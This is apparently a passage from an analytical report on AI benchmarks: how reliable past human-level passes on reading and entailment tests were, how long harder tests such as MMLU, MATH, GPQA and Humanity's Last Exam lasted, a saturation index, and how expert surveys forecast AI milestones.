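| Variant | XLNet | 89.5 | 37.5 |
| Variant | DeBERTa | 93.7 | 46.4 |
| Variant | GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 85.0 | 67.7 |
| Variant | GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 88.2 | 70.8 |

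BERT scored 64 on the original set and about half that on the variant, so the progress Bowman cited did not extend to every test of the same weakness. DeBERTa's ordinary score was above the human baseline of 91.2, yet it lost 47 points. The GPT models lost only 17 points each, and the older one did about as well as the newer. Fine-tuning on SQuAD may have taught models to rely on matching words, which few-shot prompting would avoid. But the GPT models were also much larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

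*Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) found that misleading text also lowered GPT-4's scores. On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, its F1 fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with two plausible but misleading paragraphs added, and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four. GPT-4 is several generations old, so Bowman's warning about outdated evidence now applies to this result too.

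### Errors in the answer keys

Artifacts and distracting sentences concern scores that were too high, but errors in an answer key usually lower a strong model's score. Madaan and colleagues checked MNLI's answer key against an existing dataset in which 100 people had answered each of about 1,500 of its questions. The most popular answer differed from the official one on 32% of them.

In one of these questions, the first sentence is "Sorry but that's how it is", and the second states that this is how things are, with no apologies. The answer key lists the pair as a contradiction. Of the 100 people, 40 agreed, but 48 thought the second sentence followed from the first.

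The largest Llama 3.1 model scored 64.0% on these questions when graded against the official answers and 69.7% when graded against the most popular ones. The questions are harder than average, so they can't be used to estimate the error rate for the whole test. They make up about 15% of MNLI's development set, so correcting their answers would raise the model's overall score by a little under one point if the rest of the answer key is sound. Madaan and colleagues also examined 40 of the model's errors on MNLI and found some ambiguity in every one. For a model at this level, part of the remaining gap to 100% reflects disagreement about how to interpret the English.

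On HellaSwag, people chose the official ending for 95.6% of the questions, so wrong labels can affect only about four points of the score, unless people often made the same mistakes as the answer key. GPT-4 and people were only 0.3 points apart in 2023, so errors in the key could determine which scored higher, but not whether GPT-4 was close to human level. Badly written wrong endings are a separate problem, because they can make a question easier for both people and models.

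### Contamination

Contamination probably doesn't explain the first passes, because SQuAD's test set and some of GLUE's labels were private. It is a greater concern for later models. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) reviewed 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used, and concluded that it was "generally unknown" whether ability or contamination had driven saturation.

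The evidence is better for entailment tests. Madaan and colleagues trained two Llama-style models themselves, so they knew exactly what text the models had seen. They measured how much of each test question appeared in that text in runs of eight tokens, then compared the models' scores on the whole test and on the uncontaminated part. The two scores were almost the same on MNLI, SNLI and HANS. On ANLI, nearly every question overlapped with the training text, which left too few uncontaminated questions for a reliable comparison.

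Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training text of an earlier OLMo model for passages from the tests. They found the premises of more than 70% of the questions in two of ANLI's three rounds and 21% of those in MNLI, but only 1% to 4% of the longer hypotheses. This suggests the training text contained many of the articles the questions were based on but few of the questions themselves.

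The researchers also tested for memorisation more directly. A model that has memorised a question should still be able to answer it when the text is damaged, for example by deleting nouns or shuffling words. The researchers made 80 comparisons between questions whose premises were in the training text and questions whose premises were not. Only seven showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four. The average difference was less than one point.

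These searches detect exact copies and would miss a paraphrase. Most companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot search it. Contamination seems to have added at most about a point to open models' scores on entailment tests. There is no comparable figure for closed models or for most other tests.

### Which passes were real?

The best way to tell whether a model relies on a flaw in a test is to write new questions without the flaw. In autumn 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 entailment questions around sentences that had appeared on Wikipedia since 1 September, after all eight models they tested had been trained. For 168 questions, a language model wrote the second sentence in MNLI's style. For another 148, the researchers told it to avoid the best-known clues to the answer, such as negation in false sentences. They discarded any question if a volunteer checking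 it disagreed with the intended label.

The eight models correctly answered 98% to 100% of the MNLI-style questions, which contain clues, and 93% to 98% of the questions without clues. Each model scored one to five points higher on the questions with clues. With about 150 questions of each kind, a difference of this size could be chance for any one model, but it is unlikely to be chance for all eight. The new questions are easier than MNLI's, partly because the checking removed ambiguous ones.

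The researchers then deleted the nouns, which leaves a person with little to go on. They measured how much of its advantage over guessing each model kept:

R = 100 × (score after deletion − chance) / (original score − chance)

With three possible answers, chance is 33.3%, so a model that falls from 90% to 73% keeps 70% of its advantage over chance. The models kept 50% to 75% of that advantage on the MNLI-style questions and 37% to 57% on the others. When the researchers deleted everything except nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "no" and "never", the order was reversed. The models therefore used the clues when they had them but did not depend on them, since they also scored high on intact questions without clues.

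The 2018 scores on MNLI and SNLI overstated what systems could do, but the high scores of recent models mostly reflect real ability at the task. BERT's score on the argument test should not count as progress towards human level. Its score on SWAG is nearly as doubtful, because BERT could answer most of the questions without reading the captions.

On SQuAD, fine-tuned models outscored people at finding answers in ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs, and kept most of that ability when editors rewrote the text. But they remained easy to mislead, so their scores do not show that they read as well as people. Among the entailment tests of the period, RTE provides the strongest evidence that models reached human level without exploiting flaws in the test. The second sentence in each pair does not give away the answer, and the best model outscored people by 2023.

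## Did the harder tests that followed last longer?

Some did. MMLU (2020) and MATH (2021) each lasted more than three years, whereas models passed people on GLUE, SQuAD 2.0 and SuperGLUE in 20 months or less. Later tests were much harder for people, but several did not last as long. A model outscored experts on the hardest part of GPQA within ten months, and another solved nearly all of FrontierMath's top tier less than two years after the benchmark's launch. In late 2026, models are still far from saturating Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index.

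### MMLU and MATH

Most commonsense tests of 2018 and 2019 covered things that almost every child knows. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test of things people have to study. Students collected 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, many of them from free practice material for real exams. The main test, MMLU, uses 14,079 of these questions. Models see at most five worked examples per subject and are not trained on the questions, because the designers wanted to measure what a model had learned in pretraining.

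GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and its smaller versions, with up to 13 billion parameters, scored about 25%, the same as guessing. UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on older question sets, did best with 48.9%. GPT-3's scores ranged from 26% on college chemistry to 69% on US foreign policy.

Crowdworkers scored 34.5% on MMLU, so GPT-3 had already beaten the only people who took the whole test. The usual human baseline, 89.8%, is an estimate. Where Hendrycks and colleagues knew how the top 5% of candidates scored on a real exam, they used that score, which was about 87% for the US medical licensing exam. Elsewhere they made an educated guess. The estimate describes how a panel of specialists would score if each answered questions in their own field, and hardly anyone could reach it alone.

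By March 2022, the Chinchilla model had scored 67.6% on MMLU, 7.6 points more than the much larger Gopher, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). GPT-4 scored 86.4% a year later. In December 2023, Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, the first score above the expert estimate, using a method that sampled 32 answers to each question. With the usual five examples in the prompt, it scored 83.7%. Scores above 90% were common by January 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues had expected MMLU to be "an enduring and informative goalpost", and models took 39 months to pass the expert estimate.

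MATH looked even less likely to be saturated soon. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions and set aside 5,000 as the test. In one of the simpler problems, the model must work out how many different pairs of marbles someone can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones. It must give the exact final answer, which here is 7.

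"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported that the best model solved 6.9% of the problems. This was a version of GPT-2 with extra pretraining on mathematics, and it beat a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size, which solved 5.2%. Scores rose so slowly with size that, if the trend continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. The paper concluded that larger models alone would not be enough and that the field needed new algorithms.

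Six university students provided the human scores for MATH. Each had an hour to solve 20 problems and calculated by hand. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18, missing two because of arithmetic errors. Human level on MATH can therefore mean anything from 40% to 90%, and with only 20 problems, the 90% score has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

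A model passed the lower figure on MATH 15 months later, much sooner than paid forecasters had expected. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reported 50.3% for Google's 540-billion-parameter Minerva. The team trained an existing model further on mathematical text, had it write out its working before answering, and took its most common answer over many attempts. In 2021, writing out the working first had lowered accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that MATH needed new methods.

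In September 2024, OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 94.8% on MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from the MATH test. This exceeded the medallist's score 42 months after MATH was released. Akhtar and colleagues list five top scores on MATH-500 ranging from 98.2% to 99.2%, but they also report signs of contamination.

### BIG-bench and GPQA

*Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava et al., 2022) describes BIG-bench, a benchmark meant to last by being broad. More than 400 researchers contributed 204 tasks, which human raters also attempted. Few developers ran the whole collection for long, and Akhtar and colleagues left it out of their study because it lacked a sufficiently current leaderboard.

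Most later results are for a subset of BIG-bench called BIG-bench Hard. *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (Suzgun et al., 2022) selected 23 tasks on which no earlier model had beaten the average human rater. When existing models were prompted to write out their reasoning, OpenAI's Codex beat the average rater on 17 of the 23. Its overall score was 73.9%, compared with 67.7% for the average rater and 94.4% for the best rater. Much of the apparent difficulty had therefore come from asking for an immediate answer. In June 2024, Anthropic reported a score of 93.1% on BIG-bench Hard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

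GPQA, released in November 2023, was meant to contain questions that a clever person with a search engine could not answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 448 four-option questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, despite having full access to the web and spending over half an hour per question on average. People who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes that they recognised afterwards.

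Developers usually report GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Because the checkers' own answers helped determine which questions were included, their 65% score is not a suitable baseline for Diamond. OpenAI recruited new experts, who scored about 70%, and reported in September 2024 that o1 was the first model to beat them. GPT-4 had scored 39% ten months earlier.

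Six recent models score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, published by early September 2026. The top and bottom scores differ by about seven questions, so the test now does little to show which of these models is best. The announcement gives no scores for MMLU or MATH.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, launched FrontierMath in late 2024 with funding from OpenAI. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), which includes an account by one of the problem writers, describes the launch as a response to an AI system's silver-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad. The best models solved about 2% of the problems.

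By March 2025, the first three tiers had about 300 problems, from advanced undergraduate to early graduate level. A harder Tier 4 contains problems that a professional mathematician might work on or give to an advanced postdoctoral researcher. Every answer must be a single exact number, typically of 20 digits or more, so lucky guesses are very unlikely and a program can mark hundreds of problems. However, a model can earn full marks without proving anything.

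*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that GPT-5 had the best score on the first three tiers as of September 2025, at 24.8%. Tier 4 scores rose faster, although Epoch AI had suggested that some of its problems might remain unsolved by AI "for decades". *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that a system of AI agents solved 23 of 48 in May 2026, a record at the time. Epoch AI itself entered the problems into the system, and the developers could not see them. The system probably used more computation than earlier entrants, so its score is not directly comparable with theirs.

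About four months later, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on a revised version of Tier 4. Most of the published percentages fit a test of 41 problems, in which case Astra missed one. The 48% and the 97.6% are not strictly comparable because of the revision, but a change in the problems is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

OpenAI had access to many of the benchmark's problems, and *Thinking Machines* (2025) reports that only a verbal agreement barred it from training on them, although Epoch AI withheld a subset for unbiased testing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on the revised Tier 4, so the rapid rise in scores was not limited to the company with privileged access.

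### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) designed *Humanity's Last Exam* to be the last broad academic test with fixed answers that AI would need. Nearly 1,000 specialists from 50 countries contributed questions, and prizes totalling $500,000 went to the best 550 questions. One question is how many pairs of tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. About 14% of the questions require an image as well as text.

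The organisers chose the questions in three steps:

1. They ran each proposed question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts left about 13,000 questions.
2. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the subject commented on the survivors, and the contributors revised them.
3. Organisers and expert reviewers approved the final 2,500. They also kept a separate private set, to detect models that had merely fitted the public questions.

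Launch scores ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for OpenAI's o3-mini, which attempted only the questions without images. These scores were low partly because the organisers had removed questions that such models could answer. Bowman's objection to tests built from a model's failures applies to the launch scores, though less to later models' scores. The models were also overconfident, with a typical gap of more than 70 percentage points between their stated confidence and their accuracy.

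Scores then rose quickly, but they depend heavily on whether a model may use tools such as web search. The aggregator Wizwand's page *Reasoning & General on HLE Full* lists scores from February 2026 both with and without tools.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5 | 45.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5 | 45.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.8 | 43.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30.1 | 50.2 |

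Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, came last of the four without tools and first with them. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would score above 50% by the end of 2025. Models were a month late if scores with tools count, and much later if only scores without tools do. In the same month, *Watson & Holmes* (2026) reported a top score of about 38% on the public leaderboard, close to Gemini 3 Pro's score without tools.

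Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, later listed a best score of 55.5% on *Humanity's Last Exam*, for Claude Fable 5. By September 2026 OpenAI was reporting 65.0% with tools for Claude Fable 5.1, ahead of 57.2% for its own GPT-6 Astra. The exam has no overall human baseline, and nobody is an expert in all of its hundred-odd subjects. The highest achievable score is also uncertain, because experts dispute some of the official answers.

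### Tests based on paid work

SWE-bench Verified tests programming. Each of its 500 tasks gives a model the code of a real open-source project and a report of a problem with it. The model writes a fix, and automatic tests check whether it works. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after software developers had reviewed the tasks, and reported a score of 33.2% for GPT-4o. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5.

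OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026 because, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), models had seen some of the problems during training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Nobody could tell what a rise of a few points meant, since the first fault raises scores and the second lowers them. Akhtar and colleagues use the case to show that faults in a test can make scores level off while models are still improving.

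For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as design, architecture and video. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer, and people judge whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's. Every project therefore includes a human standard, unlike MMLU, for which the human figure was guessed.

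The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the standard error of the top score is about three points, so chance cannot explain a 20-point lead. Claude Fable 5.2 still falls short of the professional on nearly three in five projects.

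### What determined how long a test lasted

The table leaves out BIG-bench, which has no current overall score. Only three of its tests have a separate human score that models could pass.

| Test | Release | Best score near release | Human score | Months to pass it | Latest top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 48.9 | 89.8 (estimate) | 39 | Above 90 |
| MATH | March 2021 | 6.9 | 90 (medallist) | 42 | 99.2 on MATH-500 |
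| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 39 | About 70 | 10 | 96.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33.2 | None | n/a | 80.9 in November 2025 |
| FrontierMath | Late 2024 | 2 | None | n/a | 97.6 on Tier 4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 13.4 | None | n/a | 65.0 with tools |
| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | 2.5 | Built into each project | Not passed | 41.3 |

A test's difficulty for people doesn't reliably predict how long it will last. GPQA is harder for most people than MMLU but lasted about a quarter as long. When a test was released seems to have mattered more. The same model, o1, passed the top human scores on MATH and GPQA Diamond in the same month, although MATH was 32 months older. Training models to reason before answering raised scores on both tests, and on ARC-AGI three months later, much as pretraining had raised language scores in 2018. GPQA was released shortly before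 this change in training.

### A numerical index of saturation

Individual histories like these may be unrepresentative, so Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation in the same way on 60 text benchmarks. Their index, S, depends on how far apart the first and fifth models are. If s₁ and s₅ are those models' scores as fractions, and n is the number of test questions, then

SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/n^α + s₅(1 − s₅)/n^α)

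R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

S is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the standard error and near 0 when the gap is large. The exponent α controls how much the test's length counts. At α = 1 the formula gives the ordinary standard error. Akhtar and colleagues use α = 0.5, which treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they did not want the largest to dominate the results.

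Suppose that the best model scores 92% and the fifth 90% on 10,000 questions. The choice of α then decides the verdict.

| α | Effective number of questions | SE | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.404 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.040 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.004 | 4.9 | About 0 |

Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9, so this imaginary benchmark counts as highly saturated at their setting. But with 10,000 questions, the two-point gap between the first and fifth models is almost five ordinary standard errors, so the first is almost certainly better. At α = 0.5, S measures how close the top models' scores are, with some allowance for the length of the test, but not whether chance could explain the gap.

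With scores from September 2026, GPQA Diamond has an S of 0.93 at α = 0.5 and 0.34 at α = 1. Akhtar and colleagues used older data, with top scores from 82.9% to 87.7%, and their table mistakenly lists 564 questions for Diamond instead of 198. Correcting the count raises S from 0.80 to 0.88, but both values are in the "high" band.

A high S also doesn't mean that models have solved a test. LiveBench's best models score only about 79%, yet its S is 0.99, higher than the 0.92 for MATH-500. This is despite LiveBench's makers regularly replacing its questions to prevent contamination. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as an estimate of the highest achievable one, so S can be high either because models are near a test's ceiling or because their scores have stopped improving.

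In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) plotted the saturation index against the best score for each type of task. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, yet all but one were highly saturated. Majumdar suggests that writing quality depends partly on readers' tastes, which a prompt cannot fully specify, so no model can reach full marks. Inconsistent marking could produce the same pattern.

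### What the index found

Saturation was high or very high on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and very high on 14. The ranking of the benchmarks is more dependable than these counts, which depend on the settings. When Akhtar and colleagues raised α from 0.5 to 1, the order stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. Raising α always lowers S, so fewer benchmarks would be highly saturated.

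Akhtar and colleagues found no detectable difference in saturation between benchmarks with public and private test data, and they advise developers not to rely on secrecy alone. The evidence is thin because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of those four had saturated, the difference would not have met the usual standard for statistical significance, since there would be about a 7% chance of that result if private benchmarks saturated at the overall rate of 48%.

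Larger tests had lower saturation, but partly because the formula takes the number of questions into account. Multiplying that number by 16 doubles R at α = 0.5, which would lower an S of 0.78 to 0.38 without any change in the models' scores. The correlation therefore doesn't show that larger tests take longer to master. The advice to use larger tests still makes sense, because they can separate models that a short test cannot.

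Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the past two years, but this trend was not statistically significant without adjusting for other properties. In a regression on several properties together, age and test size were the two most consistent factors. The sample may understate the effect of age, because most benchmarks were included for having been used in at least five developers' reports since 2022, and companies tend to drop a test once their models do well on it.

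Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which may explain the difference. Benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI and BIG-bench Hard as examples that had resisted saturation. The ARC-AGI example is now out of date, since five models in OpenAI's September 2026 results scored between 97.5% and 98.5% on the original test and between 89.2% and 95.0% on its harder 2025 successor. There was no clear difference in saturation between multiple-choice and free-answer benchmarks.

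### Other ways of counting

In a simpler study, Deveci and Ataman counted a benchmark as passed once a model reached 80%. By August 2025, models had passed 27 of their 52 benchmarks. That share is close to Akhtar and colleagues' 29 of 60, but the two studies measure different things. LiveBench, at about 79%, is almost completely saturated on Akhtar and colleagues' index but would just miss the 80% threshold. A score of 80% is also well below the expert estimate on MMLU but above the experts' score on GPQA Diamond.

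Of the 25 benchmarks that no model had passed, 15 dated from 2025 and eight from 2024. The other two were older tests of video understanding. Deveci and Ataman concluded that models had passed nearly all benchmarks from before 2025, but their figures suggest a share of at most 73%. Ten of those older benchmarks remained unpassed, so the share would be 27 of 37 even if all 27 passed benchmarks were from before 2025. Deveci and Ataman also thought models would likely pass many of the remaining benchmarks within one or two years.

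Both studies draw mainly on benchmarks that large companies chose to report. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott et al., 2022) covered a much wider range, with data on 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision. It found that a large fraction quickly approached saturation, that progress often came in bursts, and that many benchmarks never came into wide use. A saturation rate of about half therefore applies to popular tests. The best published score on an unpopular test can stay low for years because nobody has tried a newer model, as seems to have happened with MathQA.

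## What did AI researchers and early forecasters expect?

Most AI researchers who recorded their expectations thought machines would take longer to handle language than they actually took. SuperGLUE's designers expected gaps between models and humans to last, but models soon closed or nearly closed them. Researchers surveyed in 2016 were about right on average across many kinds of task, but only because they were too cautious about language and programming and too optimistic about games and robots, and these errors offset each other. In 2022, a similar group expected several language milestones to take longer than the 2016 group had expected, a few months before ChatGPT reached them.

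### What the benchmark designers wrote

In 2019, Wang and colleagues presented SuperGLUE, which kept two tasks from GLUE on which models still trailed people. On RTE, a small textual entailment task, the best model scored 86.3% and people scored 93.6%. Wang and colleagues expected the remaining gap "to be difficult to close". On GLUE's Winograd schemas, the scores were 90.4% and about 96%, and they thought that gap would also be relatively hard to close.

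By 2023 models had outscored people on RTE, with a best score of 96.0%. On SuperGLUE's version of the Winograd task, which has different questions, the best model scored 98.6%, and people answered only two more questions correctly.

Wang and colleagues took the same view of SuperGLUE as a whole. They expected significant progress to require "substantive innovations" in several areas of machine learning, including learning from few examples. Models closed nearly all of the gap before the end of 2019, largely by scaling up existing methods. But Wang and colleagues gave no dates or probabilities, and a "difficult" gap could mean one that takes two years to close or ten, so nobody can score their prediction.

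In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues warned that if trends continued, progress on MATH would need "algorithmic improvements, rather than just scale", as quoted by the AI blog Planned Obsolescence. One person told them that the dataset was pointless because it was so far out of reach. Their warning was sound, but they did not predict how soon better methods would arrive. Readers could easily have expected a long wait, but it ended after 15 months with Minerva.

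Designers have a reason to overestimate how long their tests will last, since few people would spend a year building a test that they expected models to saturate within months. But HellaSwag predicted that new versions would be needed, and Humanity's Last Exam predicted that a model would score 50% slightly sooner than one did.

### How the surveys worked

The record is better for researchers outside these teams, because AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and its collaborators surveyed them three times with nearly the same questions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) gives the details of the second, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) covers the second and third together.

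| Survey | Whom the organisers contacted | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to June 2016 | 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences | 352 | 21% |
| June to August 2022 | About 4,271 authors from the same two conferences | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | 18,459 authors from five conferences and a journal | 2,778 | 15% |

Each survey listed at least 32 milestones, and each respondent answered questions about a few of them. One milestone was to write a high-school history essay, for example on how the whaling industry affected the industrial revolution, that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. Respondents estimated when this would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

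Half of the respondents said in how many years the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that the task would be feasible within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. Either way, each person supplied three points on a curve of probability against time. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve Fᵢ(t) to each person's points and averaged the curves of all N people:

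F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

The forecast date is the time at which F(t) reaches 50%.

A different team surveyed 524 researchers in late 2019, about a year after BERT appeared. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that these researchers expected several near-term milestones sooner than the 2016 group had. But AI Impacts warns that the team reworded many questions, so much of the data is not directly comparable.

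### Language milestones

The next table compares forecasts of language and programming milestones with the dates when AI reached them, as judged by Alexander in *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk. The first column of forecasts combines answers to both forms of the question, as Grace and colleagues did. The second and third give the median answer from people asked to answer with a number of years.

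| Milestone | 2016, combined | 2016, years form | 2022, years form | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Factual questions with a short answer, better than an expert | 2023 | 2021 | Mid-2026 | 2022 |
| Open-ended factual questions, better than an expert | 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
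| Transcribing speech as well as a typical person | 2024 | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| High-school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Translating as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | 2023 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Telephone banking as well as a human operator | 2024 | 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

Alexander was impressed by the 2016 survey, above all by its essay forecast, which he called exactly right. That success depends on how the question was asked. People who were asked for a number of years gave a median of seven, or 2023, while the combined forecast that Grace and colleagues published was 9.6 years, or 2026. Only 42 people considered the essay, so the median of seven years probably rests on about 20 answers.

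AI reached the first six milestones in the table one to four years earlier than the combined forecasts. The results are more mixed against the forecasts in the other column, with short factual questions a year late and telephone banking overdue. Researchers in 2016 expected most of these abilities within about ten years, and models took five to seven.

### Why the 2016 survey looks accurate overall

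In February 2023, Levermore (2023), then at the research group Rethink Priorities, graded the 2016 answers to the years form. He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. Their Brier score, the measure that ForecastBench also uses, was 0.21. The score would have been worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (about 0.27) or to come 1.5 times as fast (0.29).

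A score of 0.21 is less impressive than it sounds. Someone who knew only that ten milestones would happen, and gave every one of them the same probability of 10/32, would have scored

(10/32) × (22/32) ≈ 0.21

The researchers didn't have that knowledge, so they deserve credit for their forecast of the overall pace. But their answers only modestly predicted which milestones would come first. Levermore rounded every probability down to 10%, 50% or 90%, which is somewhat unfair to them. Six of the 24 milestones he counted at 10% had happened, as had three of the seven at 50%.

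Five of the six surprises at 10% involved language or code: transcribing speech, writing Python, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no definite answer, and explaining a program's moves in a game. The sixth was producing video of a scene from a new angle. The four failures at 50% were all in games or robotics: beating the best players of the strategy game StarCraft 2, beating the best Angry Birds players, beating novices at half of the Atari games after 20 minutes of practice, and folding laundry. The average looked right because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

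Angry Birds was the worst miss. In 2016 the combined forecast put it three years away, sooner than any other milestone, and the median answer to the years form gave it a 90% chance by 2022. According to Alexander, AI had still not done it in 2023. This may be partly because laboratories had little interest in trying. If one could have won at Angry Birds within a year of trying, the milestone was feasible all along and the forecast was right.

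The same ambiguity makes the errors on language look smaller than they were. A task must be feasible by the time someone does it, so the Python and open-ended question tasks became feasible on or before the dates in the table. If every date moved earlier, the researchers would look less over-optimistic about games and more over-cautious about language.

### Why the 2022 survey did worse

Between the first two surveys, language models passed the human baselines on GLUE, SQuAD and SuperGLUE, and GPT-3 showed what few-shot prompting could do. Yet researchers gave later dates in the second survey for seven of the eight milestones in the table, by one to six years. Only the forecast for Python code moved earlier, by one year, and it was still four years after Alexander's date. Grace and colleagues found the same tendency more widely. Of the 18 tasks for which they compared surveys, 15 had later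 forecasts in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016.

By Alexander's count, AI had reached nine of the 32 milestones by 2023, all earlier than the 2022 survey had forecast. For eight of them, the researchers had put the chance of success that early below 10%. The earliest date forecast in the survey was 2024, so any milestone reached by 2023 had to be early, and the lack of late ones is not evidence of bias. ChatGPT alone accounted for five of the nine, which makes those five closer to one surprise than to five independent ones.

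The other part of his evidence is harder to dismiss. AI had already reached three of the milestones when the survey opened. A program called Pluribus had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, yet the researchers expected AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. They expected AI to sort unfamiliar objects into classes and write simple Python in 2025, though Alexander dates both to 2021. They gave similar answers, with medians of four to ten years, for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached less than four months after the survey closed. Some respondents may have assumed that a survey about the future would not ask about the past, and so read the questions about the first three milestones as asking for something harder, but that would not explain their answers about the other five.

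Alexander suggests that people who have no worked-out view choose a number of years that sounds reasonable. They might have said that something "hard but not impossible" was six years away in 2016, and said the same in 2022. Every forecast date would then have slipped by six years between the two surveys, whereas dates would not have slipped at all if respondents had fixed ones in mind. The median milestone slipped by three years, halfway between the two.

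The theory does not fit the forecasts about mathematics. In 2016, researchers expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students, in 2051. In 2022, they expected it in 2027. They also moved their forecasts 29 years earlier for AI producing publishable theorems and 14 years earlier for it writing a best-selling novel. Respondents evidently revised their views about tasks that had once seemed remote, while treating the nearer ones as a few years off.

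The third survey took place in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. On average, forecasts for the 32 repeated tasks moved one year earlier, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. According to AI Impacts, the expected wait for AI to write a best-selling novel more than halved, which put it at about 2030. The forecast date for the history essay hardly moved. Among people who gave a number of years, the typical wait fell by 1.2 years, about as long as had passed since the previous survey. The statistical uncertainty is large, ranging from a slight increase in the wait to a fall of 2.7 years. The typical respondent still expected AI to become able to write the essay in the future, although Alexander judged that it already could.

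### How far to trust the surveys

People grading the same milestone can disagree. Levermore decided in February 2023 that AI could not yet write a history essay that would get high marks, while Alexander said it reached that milestone in 2023. Alexander also dates speech transcription to 2022 in one of his tables and lists it as unmet in another. Terms such as "high grades", "a typical human" and "good answers" are open to interpretation. Levermore estimated that 7 to 15 milestones had been reached by early 2023, a range so wide that a forecast that seems slightly pessimistic could turn out to be clearly pessimistic or optimistic.

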